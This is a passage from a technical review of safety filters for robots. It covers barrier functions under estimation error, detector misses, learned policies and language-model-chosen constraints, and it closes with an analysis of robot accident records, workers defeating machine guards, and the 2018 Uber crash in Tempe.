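*Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* addresses both limited brakes and estimation error. The filter simulates the backup manoeuvre from the estimated state and surrounds the predicted path with an envelope wide enough to contain the true one. The filter permits a command only if the whole envelope stays safe. The paper proves that a permitted command always exists, even with limits on the input.

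Suppose the bench arm's estimated speed is 0.5 m/s, but its true speed could be up to 0.05 m/s higher and the true gap between it and a stationary hand up to 2 cm smaller than measured. To be sure of stopping before the hand, the arm then needs a measured gap of 14 cm, instead of the 10 cm it would need if both estimates were exact.

The proof assumes limited sensor noise, an estimator with a known maximum error, and an exact model with no outside disturbances. Ho and colleagues' quadrotor had sudden estimation errors and disturbances, so the proof would not have covered its flights.

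### When the detector misses someone

All of these methods correct an estimate that is already roughly right, so they don't help when a detector misses a person altogether. An error margin would have to be as large as the room to cover a missed person. A filter typically creates one constraint for each person detected, so if nobody is detected, it has no constraint to enforce and passes the nominal command unchanged.

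Kapoor, Higgins and colleagues (2025) show how much this matters in *Demonstrating ViSafe*. They fitted a drone with six cameras, a neural network that detects other aircraft, and a barrier filter that turns the drone away from them. They then flew other drones head-on toward it, across its path, and ahead of it at a lower speed. Without the filter, the aircraft would have come closer together than a preset distance in every encounter. The table shows how often they still did with the filter on.

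| Tests | Other aircraft above the horizon | Other aircraft below the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Real flights | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Simulation | 605 of 6,000 (10%) | 5,466 of 6,000 (91%) |

The tests in both columns used the same barrier function. When the other aircraft was below the horizon, the ground behind it changed quickly from frame to frame, and the network could not track the aircraft consistently. In the real flights, the average closest distance was about 60 metres in both positions, so the average alone does not show the problem. The drone kept its distance in further head-on tests with closing speeds of up to 144 km/h.

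Kapoor and co-authors acknowledge that the barrier gives a formal guarantee only if the detector never misses an aircraft. Their detector has a 95% chance of tracking an aircraft that covers 14 pixels, which corresponds to a distance of about 287 metres for the slower of the two drones they flew at it. They suggest supporting a safety case with standards compliance and large-scale statistical testing, which is close to Koopman's position.

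Taking more pictures helps less when a camera's misses aren't random, and they seldom are. If a workbench camera took 30 frames a second and missed the worker's hand in 1% of them at random, the chance of missing it for half a second would be 1 in 10³⁰. But if the worker's glove is the same colour as the bench, a camera that misses the hand in one frame will probably miss it in the next too.

### How far a person can move before the robot stops

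Even after locating someone, the robot needs an assumption about how they will move while it brakes. Suppose the worker's hand is at rest and the bench arm needs 0.41 seconds to react and stop. The table compares four assumptions, using 10 m/s² as an example limit on the hand's acceleration.

| Assumption about the hand | Distance to allow for |
|---|---|
| It moves towards the arm at 2 m/s from the start | 0.82 m |
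| It accelerates at up to 10 m/s² and never exceeds 2 m/s | 0.62 m |
| It stays near its predicted position, with 95% probability | 0.06 m |
| It keeps its present speed and acceleration | 0 m |

The first row uses the fixed speed from ISO 13855, so it doesn't require measuring how fast the hand is moving. The second uses a simple reachable set. Althoff's group uses sets of this kind, which can be smaller when the model includes anatomy, since a hand cannot be more than an arm's length from its shoulder. Both methods fail if the hand moves faster than 2 m/s.

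The third row assumes a learned model that predicts no movement, and reuses the 6 cm error from the earlier example of conformal prediction. This prediction lets the arm work much closer to the worker, but the model's errors are likely to be largest when the worker does something unusual, such as grabbing at a falling part. The fourth row is the least cautious because it does not allow for the hand starting to move.

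Engineers can test these limits only by recording people. By the rule of three, they would need to record 3 million reaches, with none faster than 2 m/s, to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in a million exceeds that speed. At one reach every ten seconds, this would take more than 1,000 eight-hour shifts. The recordings would also have to include people slipping or panicking, which rarely happens during filming.

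Tests of whole systems among people are still small. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) reports ten trials in which one or two pedestrians deliberately crossed a wheeled robot's path. The robot never hit anyone, but that result is consistent with a true collision rate of up to 26%. In a representative run, the barrier value fell slightly below zero as the pedestrians passed. The paper lists several possible reasons, including wheel slip in turns and noisy, delayed estimates of the pedestrians' positions. Nobody was in danger, because the barrier used radii 5 cm larger than the actual ones for both the robot and the pedestrians.

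### A barrier against a standard safety module

*Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) compares a barrier with the usual method of speed and separation monitoring on a UR10e arm. The usual method assumes that the person is always walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s. It slows the arm along its planned path and stops it when the person is too close. The barrier uses the person's measured speed and acceleration instead. It assumes that the person's acceleration will stay constant while the arm brakes, predicts the smallest distance between the person and the arm during that time, and keeps that distance above 25 cm.

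Two controllers used this barrier. One could move the arm as far from its path as necessary to avoid the person. The other could slow the arm down and let it leave its path only slightly. Each controller ran for 15,000 seconds in simulation, repeating a pick-and-place task while a recording of a real person's movements played.

| Controller | Laps completed | Average time per lap | Path points reached |
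|---|---|---|---|
| Standard module | 41 | 366 s | 100% |
| Barrier, free to leave the path | 994 | 15 s | 63% |
| Barrier, kept near the path | 789 | 19 s | 93% |

The standard module ran the arm at 15% of its planned speed on average, compared with 81% for the barrier that kept it near its path. Parma and colleagues attribute the difference to frequent stops, but they do not report the number of stops or how close the arm came to the person. Software chose the controllers' settings partly to minimize safety violations, but the paper does not report how many violations occurred.

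#### Where the gain comes from

Much of the gain depends on a weaker assumption about the person. The paper's arm has a reaction time of 0.15 seconds and brakes at 2.5 m/s². With these figures, the standard module stops the arm completely when a person is 0.49 m away. If the person is standing still, the barrier lets the arm approach at up to 0.78 m/s from the same distance. The arm would need 0.46 seconds to stop and would come to rest 25 cm from the person.

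If she starts to move during that time, those 25 cm are her only protection. She would use them up by moving at an average of 0.54 m/s, about a third of the standard module's assumed walking speed. Someone reaching for a part can easily move faster.

The comparison also changes two things at once, since only the controllers with a barrier could leave the path to get around the person. A fairer test would give the standard module the person's measured speed, or make all three controllers stay exactly on the path. The recorded person also could not react to the robot, whereas a real worker might step back from an arm that swerved towards them.

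Parma and co-authors also ran the barrier on the real arm with a live person. When the person moved quickly towards the arm, the barrier value sometimes became negative while the arm was still moving towards them, because the prediction had changed faster than the arm could brake. The controller then slowed the arm and usually reversed it. They suggest increasing the 25 cm margin, which would lose some of the speed the method had gained. Their conclusion that the method "mathematically guarantees safety" is too strong, because it was meant to keep the barrier value from becoming negative and did not always do so in the live test.

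### Hidden people and certified sensors

Even a sensor that works perfectly can miss a person behind an object. To keep a hard constraint, the filter has to restrict the robot as if someone were standing just out of sight and about to reach out. Suppose a stack of boxes half a metre from the gripper hides part of the bench. A hand could emerge from behind it at 2 m/s, so the arm must move towards the boxes at no more than about 0.28 m/s to stop before contact. This limit always applies, even when nobody is there.

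Some drone filters follow the same principle by treating any space the cameras have not yet mapped as an obstacle. This works well when the drone can look around before it moves. An arm fixed to a bench often blocks its own camera's view, and the hidden area changes with every movement. A second camera on the other side would reduce that area, but the system would then have to combine the two views correctly.

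Safety laser scanners avoid much of this complexity. A scanner sweeps a beam across a flat area and signals when anything enters it. It does not have to recognise a person, so engineers can test it with simple objects of known size and reflectivity. But a scanner near the floor detects legs and not hands. It cannot measure how far someone is reaching across a bench, so the engineer has to allow for the longest possible reach.

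A camera that tracks hands and elbows, usually with a neural network, provides the missing information. Its accuracy may depend on lighting, clothing and posture, and nobody can list every combination that would make it fail. Still, Parma and colleagues write that manufacturers have begun to offer certified systems that track people in real time, following the 2022 publication of IEC TS 61496-4-3, a specification for vision-based protective devices. In their experiment, a stereo camera tracked 18 points on the body and a radar sensor checked the person's position.

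A camera must be more reliable if it can raise the arm's speed than if it can only lower it. When a certified scanner sets the arm's maximum speed and the camera can only reduce it, the speed stays acceptable even if the camera misses a hand. In the UR10e experiment, the camera's measurements allowed the arm to move faster than the standard module would have permitted, so if the camera missed a hand, the arm could be moving too fast to stop in time.

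## Whether the constraint holds when a learned policy drives the robot

Even when a camera finds the worker's hand, the safety filter still has to handle whatever command the nominal controller sends next. In theory, the filter works with any controller. In many newer research robots, the nominal controller is a *learned policy*, a neural network that engineers train instead of programming. It may turn camera images and a written instruction directly into joint motions, and nobody can predict everything it might do.

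### Training for safety and enforcing it

Engineers can address safety during training or while the robot is running. Training usually penalizes unsafe commands, which discourages them but does not rule them out. Kim calls a policy trained this way "safety-informed" to distinguish it from a safe one. While the robot is running, a filter can enforce the constraint.

Kim compared the two approaches in simulated crowds. He trained one policy with an ordinary reward and another with an extra reward based on the barrier condition. He ran both policies with and without the same barrier filter, for 500 episodes per condition. The table gives the share of episodes with a collision when 20 obstacles moved around the robot.

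| Reward during training | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.4% | 10.8% |
| Barrier-based | 15.6% | 9.8% |

For the ordinary policy, the filter prevented 43 of 97 collisions, far more than chance would explain. The barrier-based reward prevented 19, a difference that chance alone would produce about one time in nine. With the filter on, the two policies differed by only five collisions. The success rate rose by as much as the collision rate fell, so the filter did not stop the robot from completing its task.

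A robot that collides in a tenth of its episodes is not keeping a hard constraint. Weak brakes were not the cause, because this simulated robot moved at exactly the commanded speed. One of Kim's explanations is that several obstacles can require incompatible commands, as the person and the wall did in the earlier example. If two people walk towards the robot from opposite sides at speed w, a command can satisfy both constraints only if

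h₁ + h₂ ≥ 2w/α

where h₁ and h₂ are the room left on each side. With a gain of 2 per second and people walking at 1 m/s, the filter has no permitted command once the room on the two sides adds up to less than a metre. In an open hall the robot could move sideways, but in a crowd someone may be there too.

Kim also points to the 0.1 seconds between commands, during which a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 16 cm. He did not measure how much each cause contributed. Neither cause depends on using a neural network, so a hand-written controller could have the same problem.

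### When the correction confuses the policy

The filter's correction can cause a problem specific to learned policies. Suppose engineers train the bench arm's policy on 50 recordings in which the gripper always moves low across the bench. A worker's hand gets in the way, and the filter lifts the gripper 20 cm to avoid it. The camera now shows a view that appears in none of the recordings, a situation engineers call *out of distribution*, and the network's next command may have little to do with the task. A valid filter will still keep the arm off the hand, but the arm may wander or drop the screw.

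The idea that one filter suits every policy needs qualifying. Hsu and colleagues show that, with a perfect filter, a designer can look for the best policy without considering safety separately, but they evaluate each policy with the filter already in place. If a policy is trained on recordings made without a filter, its training data contains no examples of continuing after a filter's correction.

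Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, avoid the problem by keeping the arm on its intended path. Their filter is for *diffusion policies*, networks that refine random numbers in several passes into a short sequence of motions. The filter plans a smooth path through the sequence. Then, 1,000 times a second, it uses reachable sets to check that the arm could still brake along that path in time, as in the shields from Althoff's group. If a check fails, the arm slows down or stops on the path and continues once the person has moved away.

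Slowing the arm could itself give the network inputs unlike those it was trained on. On the real arm, Römer and colleagues therefore give the network only camera images and joint angles, which look much the same whether the arm has slowed down or is moving at full speed.

They compared their filter with the barrier filter designed for the deep-fryer robot. The table shows how often the robot completed its task.

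| Test | Barrier filter | Path-consistent filter |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, average of three tasks | 4% | 72% |
| Real arm sorting blocks beside a person | 43% | 80% |

The claimed improvements of 68% and 37% are differences between these figures in percentage points. The figures measure completed tasks, not prevented injuries. The simulated comparison is slightly uneven because the version that completed 72% of tasks allows gentle contact with the moving object, while the barrier does not. A version that requires the arm to be at rest before contact completed 69%. The real-arm figures are based on 30 runs each, with 24 successes against 13.

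Across all the real-arm tests, the policies without a filter broke the safety constraint 56% of the time. A violation means that the arm was moving with too much energy at a moment when it and the person could have collided, whether or not they did. With the filter, there were no violations in 120 runs, and the average success rate was about the same as without it. In one task, the robot put a fork into a mouth under an energy limit of 0.001 joules, the energy of a 2 kg mass moving at about 3 cm/s. The measured runs used a printed face with a hole for the mouth, and a real person took part only in a demonstration.

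Only the policy is learned here. Engineers specify the constraint and the models of the arm and the person, so it is still possible to prove that the arm satisfies the constraint. The proof assumes known limits on the error in the person's measured position, the person's speed and the arm's deviation from its planned path. It also relies on people eventually moving away. If someone leaves a box on the path, the arm can only stop in front of it. Römer and colleagues say they designed the method for moving obstacles.

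Another approach builds the constraint into the process that generates the motion, so no separate filter has to correct the motion afterwards. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) does this with barrier constraints. Römer and colleagues object that earlier methods of this kind also altered the policy's behaviour, and needed so much computation that they could be used only on simple systems or for planning in advance.

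### Keeping water away from a laptop

A filter that prevents collisions will let a robot carry a full cup of water over a laptop because the cup doesn't touch the laptop, even though the water could spill. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adds semantic constraints, which depend on what the objects are.

Their software builds a three-dimensional map of labelled objects from camera images. It then prompts GPT-4o, a language model, to identify unsafe positions for the object in the gripper. If the output rules out holding a cup of water above the laptop, the software extends the laptop's shape upwards beyond the arm's reach and turns the extended shape into a barrier. The model's output also determines where the arm should be more cautious. In one demonstration, this meant replacing α(h) = h² with h²/4, which cut the arm's maximum speed towards the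 boundary to a quarter of what was otherwise allowed.

A language model therefore chooses the constraints, and a conventional barrier with a known model of the arm enforces them. The proof still holds, but only for the constraints the language model produced. On a test set of more than 50 constraints, the language model found 99% of the correct ones, and 60% of those it proposed were correct, so it errs towards caution. If it missed 1% of the hazards in a kitchen with 200, the filter would still fail to guard against about two of them. Brunke and colleagues adjusted their prompt until the results were accurate enough, so the figures may be optimistic for new scenes.

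The rule against tilting the cup has no such proof. It was made a penalty to reduce the risk that the quadratic program would have no solution.

They tested the filter on a real arm with people steering it. When the arm carried water near a laptop and books, it broke a constraint 59% of the time without a filter and 42% of the time with a filter that used only geometry. With the semantic filter, it broke none in any scene over 40 trajectories. The count covers only constraints that the software had generated, and the objects stood still, which Kim would consider an easy test. But the geometric filter failed among the same stationary objects, so the added constraints made a difference.

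The filter may also help with unfamiliar situations. In a user study, people steering the arm completed 132 bottle transports an hour with the filter and 120 without it, and the share of time in violation fell from 5% to zero. A policy trained on recordings made with the filter on would have examples of the filter's corrections in its training data.

### Filters learned from camera images

Some failures are easy to recognise in a picture but very hard to describe in equations, such as sweets spilling from an open bag. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, train a filter on camera images instead. It has three learned parts:

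1. A *world model* compresses each image into a list of numbers z, the latent state, and predicts how z will change after a given command.
2. A classifier gives each latent state a score ℓ(z), which is negative if the image shows a spill.
3. A value function estimates whether a spill is still avoidable.

The value function follows the same idea as Hamilton-Jacobi reachability:

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max over commands of V(predicted next z)}

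If V is negative, either the sweets have spilled or no command can stop them from spilling. The filter passes a command if the predicted next value of V is above a small threshold. Otherwise a second learned policy, trained to keep V high, takes over.

Nakamura and colleagues trained the filter for a Franka arm on 1,300 recordings, including 150 spills. To test it, they deliberately taught a policy to lift a bag of Skittles by its closed end. The policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. In three of those four spills, only one sweet fell out. With only 15 runs, the true spill rate with the filter could be anywhere from 8% to 55%.

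The filter worked on Skittles bags of other colours but did not prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which were stiffer. Even in a much simpler simulation, where a car had to avoid one obstacle, the learned filter kept the car safe in only 240 of 250 runs from starting points where an exact controller would have succeeded. The constraint, the model and the value function are all learned, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their implementation has no formal assurances. The tests provide only a measured failure rate for situations like those tested.

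*AnySafe* (2025) lets a user specify the constraint for such a filter with an image while the robot is in use, but the constraint and the model are still learned.

#### When the world model is wrong

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) warn in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* that a learned filter can classify a dangerous situation as safe because its training data included nothing similar. Their filter estimates the world model's uncertainty and steers the robot away from situations where that uncertainty exceeds a threshold set by conformal prediction.

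*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) shows that an uncertainty measure based on comparing the predictions of several networks can fail when the networks all make the same mistake. In the paper's simulation, a car entered a slippery area and moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The networks' predictions continued to agree until the car crashed.

Cao and Bansal instead compare each prediction with the latent state inferred from the next camera image. They use recent errors to set a radius q and then take the worst value nearby:

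V̄ = min of V(z) over all z within q of the predicted state

When the predictions are accurate, q is small and the filter rarely interferes. As they get worse, q grows, up to a set limit, and the filter acts earlier.

They tested four filters on a real robot arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin, in 480 runs that replayed recorded motions. When the camera images were ten frames old, about 0.7 seconds, the best of the other filters prevented half as many failures as theirs. Because the motions were recorded, these tests could not show whether the filter's corrections would confuse a policy. In a simulated task with a live policy, their filter left more runs unfinished when the world model's errors increased. The filter from Seo and colleagues had the fewest failures in those conditions, but it often stalled the robot.

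Cao and Bansal prove a bound on how often the prediction error exceeds q, but not on how often the tomato misses the bin. With their hardware settings, there is at least a 75% chance that no more than 56% of the errors in a ten-second run exceed q. The theorem assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, which may not be true once the filter changes the robot's motion. Cao and Bansal state that the method gives no formal safety guarantee.

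### Safety layers for robots that follow instructions

A *vision-language-action model* is a large network that takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the bowl on the cabinet" and produces robot motions. SafeVLA adds safety constraints during the model's training. In *VLSA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) object that such retraining takes a lot of resources and usually treats safety as a penalty. Their alternative, AEGIS, leaves the model unchanged and adds a barrier filter to its output.

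AEGIS uses a separate vision-language model to identify the most critical obstacle. A detector finds that object in the image, and depth cameras measure its shape. The software encloses the object and the gripper in ellipsoids, which the barrier keeps apart. The filter's calculation takes about 0.36 milliseconds per step, less than 2% of the control cycle.

Hu and colleagues tested AEGIS in 1,600 simulated episodes with obstacles near the target or in the robot's way.

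| Result | Without AEGIS | With AEGIS |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes without a collision | 17.1% | 68.9% |
| Tasks completed | 57.8% | 67.5% |

When the gripper could move but not rotate, the share of episodes without a collision rose from 18.7% to 77.9%. These are large improvements, but the robot still hit something in a fifth to a third of episodes, despite a theorem that the gripper cannot collide with the obstacle.

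The theorem assumes that the software has identified the right obstacle and that the ellipsoid encloses all of it. But before fitting the ellipsoid, the software discards the 20% of measured points furthest from the object's centre, which removes stray measurements but can also remove part of the object. Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions mainly to such perception errors. The barrier also covers only the gripper, so the rest of the arm can hit things. A proof is still possible because the robot model is a simple formula and the barrier is conventional. But learned software chooses and locates the obstacle, so the collision rate is a better guide than the proof to how the whole system behaves.

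AEGIS also pushed the robot into unfamiliar positions, often higher than those in the training data, and the robot sometimes failed to finish the task from there. On the longest tasks, with the gripper free to rotate, the success rate fell from 54.3% to 46.3%.

Later work differs in how much of the safety decision depends on a learned model. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) proposes a filter guided by attention, the weights a network gives to different parts of its input. *Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs* (2026) restricts a language model to a fixed set of commands. Software turns these commands into motions and checks them for collisions before the arm moves. The collision rule is not learned, but the check depends on the accuracy of the robot's map of the scene. On a real robot pouring liquids and grains, the system completed tasks more reliably than a scripted policy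 or an unrestricted language model.

The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) explains why few systems handle all of safety in one layer. A barrier is fast enough to run at every control step but does not account for what objects mean. A language model can interpret a rule such as "stay away from" a given object, but it runs in a slower loop.

### Whether an unproven filter can prevent more harm

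Supporters of learned filters can reply that a proof is of little use if it covers only a small share of accidents. Suppose a kitchen robot without a filter would cause 20 collisions and 80 spills or breakages a month. A proven collision filter that worked perfectly would prevent 20 of these 100 accidents. The Skittles filter reduced spills by 64%, and a learned filter that did as well on every kind of accident would prevent 64. Counting every accident equally, the proven filter would be better only if collisions made up more than 64% of the total.

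This argument works well for spilled water and broken cups but is weaker for injuries, because a simple count gives a crushed hand the same weight as a spilled sweet. The 64% also comes from one kind of accident with one kind of bag, and the M&M's tests show how quickly performance can drop. A learned filter also needs examples of failure. Engineers can record 150 spills, but for crushed hands they would have to rely on dummies or simulation, which may differ from real accidents.

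An engineer can also use both filters. If the proven filter runs last, every command that reaches the motors has passed its check, so an error in the learned filter cannot invalidate the proof. When the two conflict, the arm may spill the water to avoid hitting the worker's hand.

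## Whether people are hurt by failed constraints or by absent ones

A safety filter can protect the worker's hand only if it is switched on, has a constraint that covers the danger, and controls the motion that would injure her. Accident records give some idea of how often these conditions hold. In a given accident, a protective function may have failed while running, someone may have bypassed it, it may not have covered the task, or the machine may never have had one. Better enforcement algorithms can directly prevent only the first kind of accident.

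### Deaths and injuries on record

In *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, Layne (2023), of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, counted 41 deaths. Layne searched a national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot" and "driverless", then read each description to confirm that a robot was involved.

| Detail in the description | Deaths | Share |
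|---|---|---|
| The robot was fixed in place | 34 | 83% |
| The robot hit the person while moving under its own power | 32 | 78% |
| Someone was maintaining the robot | 24 | 59% |
| The robot had a cell, cage or light curtain | 10 | 24% |

Seventeen descriptions specify the maintenance task, which in 12 of them was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or tracing a fault. The last two rows of the table are minimums, because many descriptions leave such details out. Maintenance appears in 42% of the descriptions up to 2004 and in 73% of the later, longer ones. The search would also have missed deaths whose descriptions used another word for the robot, such as "manipulator".

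In *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024) found 77 robot accidents in employers' reports of severe injuries to OSHA from 2015 to 2022. Fixed robots caused 54, which mainly led to amputated fingers and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, which mainly led to fractures of the legs and feet. Employers must report every amputation to OSHA but not every fracture, so amputations are probably over-represented. After analysing the tasks, triggers and contributing factors, the researchers concluded that workplaces need guards, and collision-avoidance systems that can detect a single hand or foot.

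*Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) is the largest collection and covers less serious injuries. Of its 1,076 claims, 85% involved no more than a week off work. Reviewers classified 75.7% of the claims as involving robotic arms in collaborative applications, in a workspace shared with people. This is weak evidence that arms designed to work beside people cause most injuries, because the reviewers inferred the category from descriptions of one to three sentences, and their examples of collaborative applications include welding and material handling, which ordinary industrial robots also do. Manufacturing workers filed 68 claims in 2001, seven years before Universal Robots sold its first arm, and 23 in 2020. Many of the "collaborative" robots were therefore probably ordinary ones that people were loading, cleaning or repairing.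 In 55% of the claims, the reviewers could not tell whether the robot had a cage.

The number of Ohio claims fell by 51% over the period, and Suresh and colleagues suggest that safety standards may have helped. But they lacked reliable employee numbers, so they could not calculate a claim rate, and a fall in the number of insured workers would also have reduced claims.

None of these records includes how many hours people spent within reach of a robot. Factories worldwide installed about 50,000 industrial robots in 1993 and 400,000 in 2017, while US deaths stayed at seven to nine in each five- or six-year period. The risk per robot may well have fallen, but the installation figures are not specific to the United States and do not measure time spent near robots.

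Official statistics also have no standard code for robots, so Layne, and Suresh and colleagues, had to search for keywords. Near misses go unrecorded because an employer has no death, severe injury or claim to report when an arm stops a centimetre from someone's head. The records also lag behind the technology. CDC's *Robotics in the Workplace*, the NIOSH overview page, refers readers to Layne's study, whose data end in 2017.

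### What investigators found

In 2015 a driverless forklift killed a 45-year-old man at a water-bottling plant in Washington State. Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues, in *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations*, describe what investigators believe happened. The vehicle's sensors detected an object in its path, so it stopped and sounded an alarm. The man went to remove a piece of plastic from the forks and was probably bending or kneeling under them, outside the area the sensors covered. Once he removed the plastic, the vehicle restarted automatically, and the raised forks came down and crushed him.

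According to this account, no safety function failed. The vehicle stopped for an obstacle and restarted when it was gone, as its designers intended. A barrier function using the same sensors would have had no constraint for a person under the forks. The manufacturer required workers to press the emergency stop before clearing an obstruction, and the man apparently did not. Washington State FACE Program (2018), the state's official report, notes that plastic torn from pallet wrapping often obstructed the sensors, so clearing it was probably routine. A vehicle that stayed still until someone restarted it from a safe place would have protected him even if he did not press the emergency stop.

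In two early robot-related deaths, the victims bypassed safeguards that were in place. NIOSH investigated its first robot-related death in 1984, after a man entered the cell of a die-casting robot without shutting off its power. Posch (2026), in *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood*, adds that a safety rail with an interlocked gate surrounded the robot. The man crossed the rail to clean up scrap metal, and the back end of the robot crushed him. He had completed a one-week robotics course three weeks earlier. Posch also describes a death in Japan in 1981, when a maintenance worker climbed over a fence. Opening the fence would have cut the robot's power.

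Layne summarises two further investigations. In one, somebody accidentally tripped a light sensor, and a robotic platform struck the victim. In the other, a worker had climbed on top of a robot to look for maintenance tools when the moulding machine started its next cycle. The usual protection for such work is *lockout*, in which each worker padlocks the power switch in the off position before going in, so that the robot cannot start its next cycle whatever its software does.

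A better case for a safety filter comes from an accident with a demolition robot, a remote-controlled machine that breaks up concrete. Schoonover and colleagues describe an operator who wore the controller at his waist. When he tried to move the power cable, he bumped the controller against the machine, which moved and pinned him to a wall. A filter is meant to catch dangerous commands like this accidental one, but it would have needed a sensor that could detect him beside the machine. The investigators recommended considering a proximity warning system. They also recommended a simpler rule, that nobody should enter the danger zone until the machine is in emergency-stop mode.

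### Why people defeat safeguards

A worker who climbs over a fence once takes a risk for a few minutes, but some people disable safeguards for weeks, often because the safeguards slow their work. Suppose a light curtain stops the bench arm needlessly five times a shift and prevents a real injury once in ten years. With 230 shifts a year, the worker sees 11,500 needless stops for each useful one. She can easily conclude that the curtain only interrupts her, and if her employer pays her per finished part, each stop also costs her money.

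German accident insurers have twice asked safety specialists how often machine safeguards are defeated. Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth (2006), in *Bypassing and Defeating Protective Devices of Machines*, collected 940 questionnaires about metalworking companies and analysed 202 defeated safeguards in detail. *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, from the insurers' umbrella organisation DGUV, reports a survey of 839 people in many industries from 2020 to 2022. Both surveys cover machinery in general, not only robots.

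| Average estimate | 2006, metalworking | 2020–2022, all industries |
|---|---|---|
| Defeated permanently | 14% | 10% |
| Defeated for certain tasks | 23% | 17% |
| Total | 37% | 27% |

Much of the fall from 37% to 27% may come from the later survey's inclusion of other industries, since its estimate for woodworking and metalworking companies was still 39.6%. However, 57% of the later respondents thought the problem had declined over ten years. The figures are specialists' estimates, and the later survey recruited people partly through trade fairs and social media, where those already worried about the problem may have been more likely to answer.

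The answers about which safeguards people defeat, and when, are probably more reliable than the overall percentages. In the later survey, 63% of respondents named fault-finding and clearing among the tasks for which people most often defeat safeguards, and about half named set-up or repair. The fatal accidents Layne studied happened during much the same tasks. These tasks often require someone to watch the machine closely while it moves, and if the manufacturer has not provided a safe mode for this, the worker must choose between defeating the guard and leaving the fault. Lüken and colleagues found machines with operating modes that nobody could use without defeating a safeguard.

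Workers also tend to underestimate the danger. Operators in the 2006 study rated the hazard from a defeated safeguard much lower than inspectors did. DGUV's *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen* (2021) says that most people who work at a machine with a defeated safeguard know about it, but few feel at greater risk. Experts attribute about a quarter of machine accidents to defeated safeguards. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022) estimates that these accidents cause roughly 10,000 injuries a year in Germany, some of them fatal.

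Managers often know that workers defeat safeguards, so a worker who bypasses a gate may be doing what her supervisor expects. Half of the respondents in the later survey said that a superior had known about a defeated safeguard, and 21% had seen the machine maker's own staff defeat one. In companies that tolerated the practice, people defeated safeguards on 33% of machines, compared with 23% elsewhere. Respondents from those companies also reported accidents caused by defeated safeguards about twice as often.

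Among respondents, 45% said that people frequently or permanently defeat movable guards such as interlocked gates, but only 15% said this of devices such as light barriers and pressure-sensitive mats. DGUV attributes the difference to how little these devices get in the way. This suggests that better algorithms could indirectly reduce tampering. In the UR10e simulation by Parma and colleagues, the barrier that stayed near the path ran the arm more than five times as fast as the standard module did. If the faster controller is safe enough, workers have less reason to disable it.

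### The Uber crash in Tempe

Engineers can also suppress a safety function because of false alarms. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's own software was driving the car, a modified Volvo, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, uses the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the collision. The table shows some of the changes in how the software interpreted what it detected.

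| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

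The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian because its design did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time it changed her classification, it also discarded her earlier positions, so it kept treating her as stationary, or as traffic in the next lane, while she walked steadily across the road. Fraichard had criticised museum robots for a similar error.

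When the software finally predicted a collision, a function called *action suppression* held back the brakes for one second to give the software time to check the hazard or the driver time to take over. The function applied in emergencies, which Uber had defined as situations that required braking at more than 7 m/s², or building up the braking faster than 5 m/s² each second. Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because it was concerned that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. After that second, the car would brake if braking within those limits could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, rather than brake fully to reduce the force of the impact.

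The alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The driver had been looking down towards her phone, and she did not brake until 0.7 seconds after the impact. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. It found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

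The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, but Uber disabled it whenever the company's software was driving. Uber did this "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior", according to the preliminary report quoted by the Los Angeles Times (2018). The NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a layer of protection without fully replacing it.

#### Which part of the system mattered most

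The recorded speeds allow a rough comparison of these faults. When the software first classified Herzberg as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres from her. Even within Uber's limits on braking, it could have stopped in about 42 metres. By 1.2 seconds before impact, it was about 22 metres away and could no longer stop within those limits. If it had started braking then, without the one-second delay, it would still have hit her at more than 30 mph because of the limit on how quickly braking could build up. Immediate full braking of 7 m/s² would have reduced the impact speed to under 20 mph.

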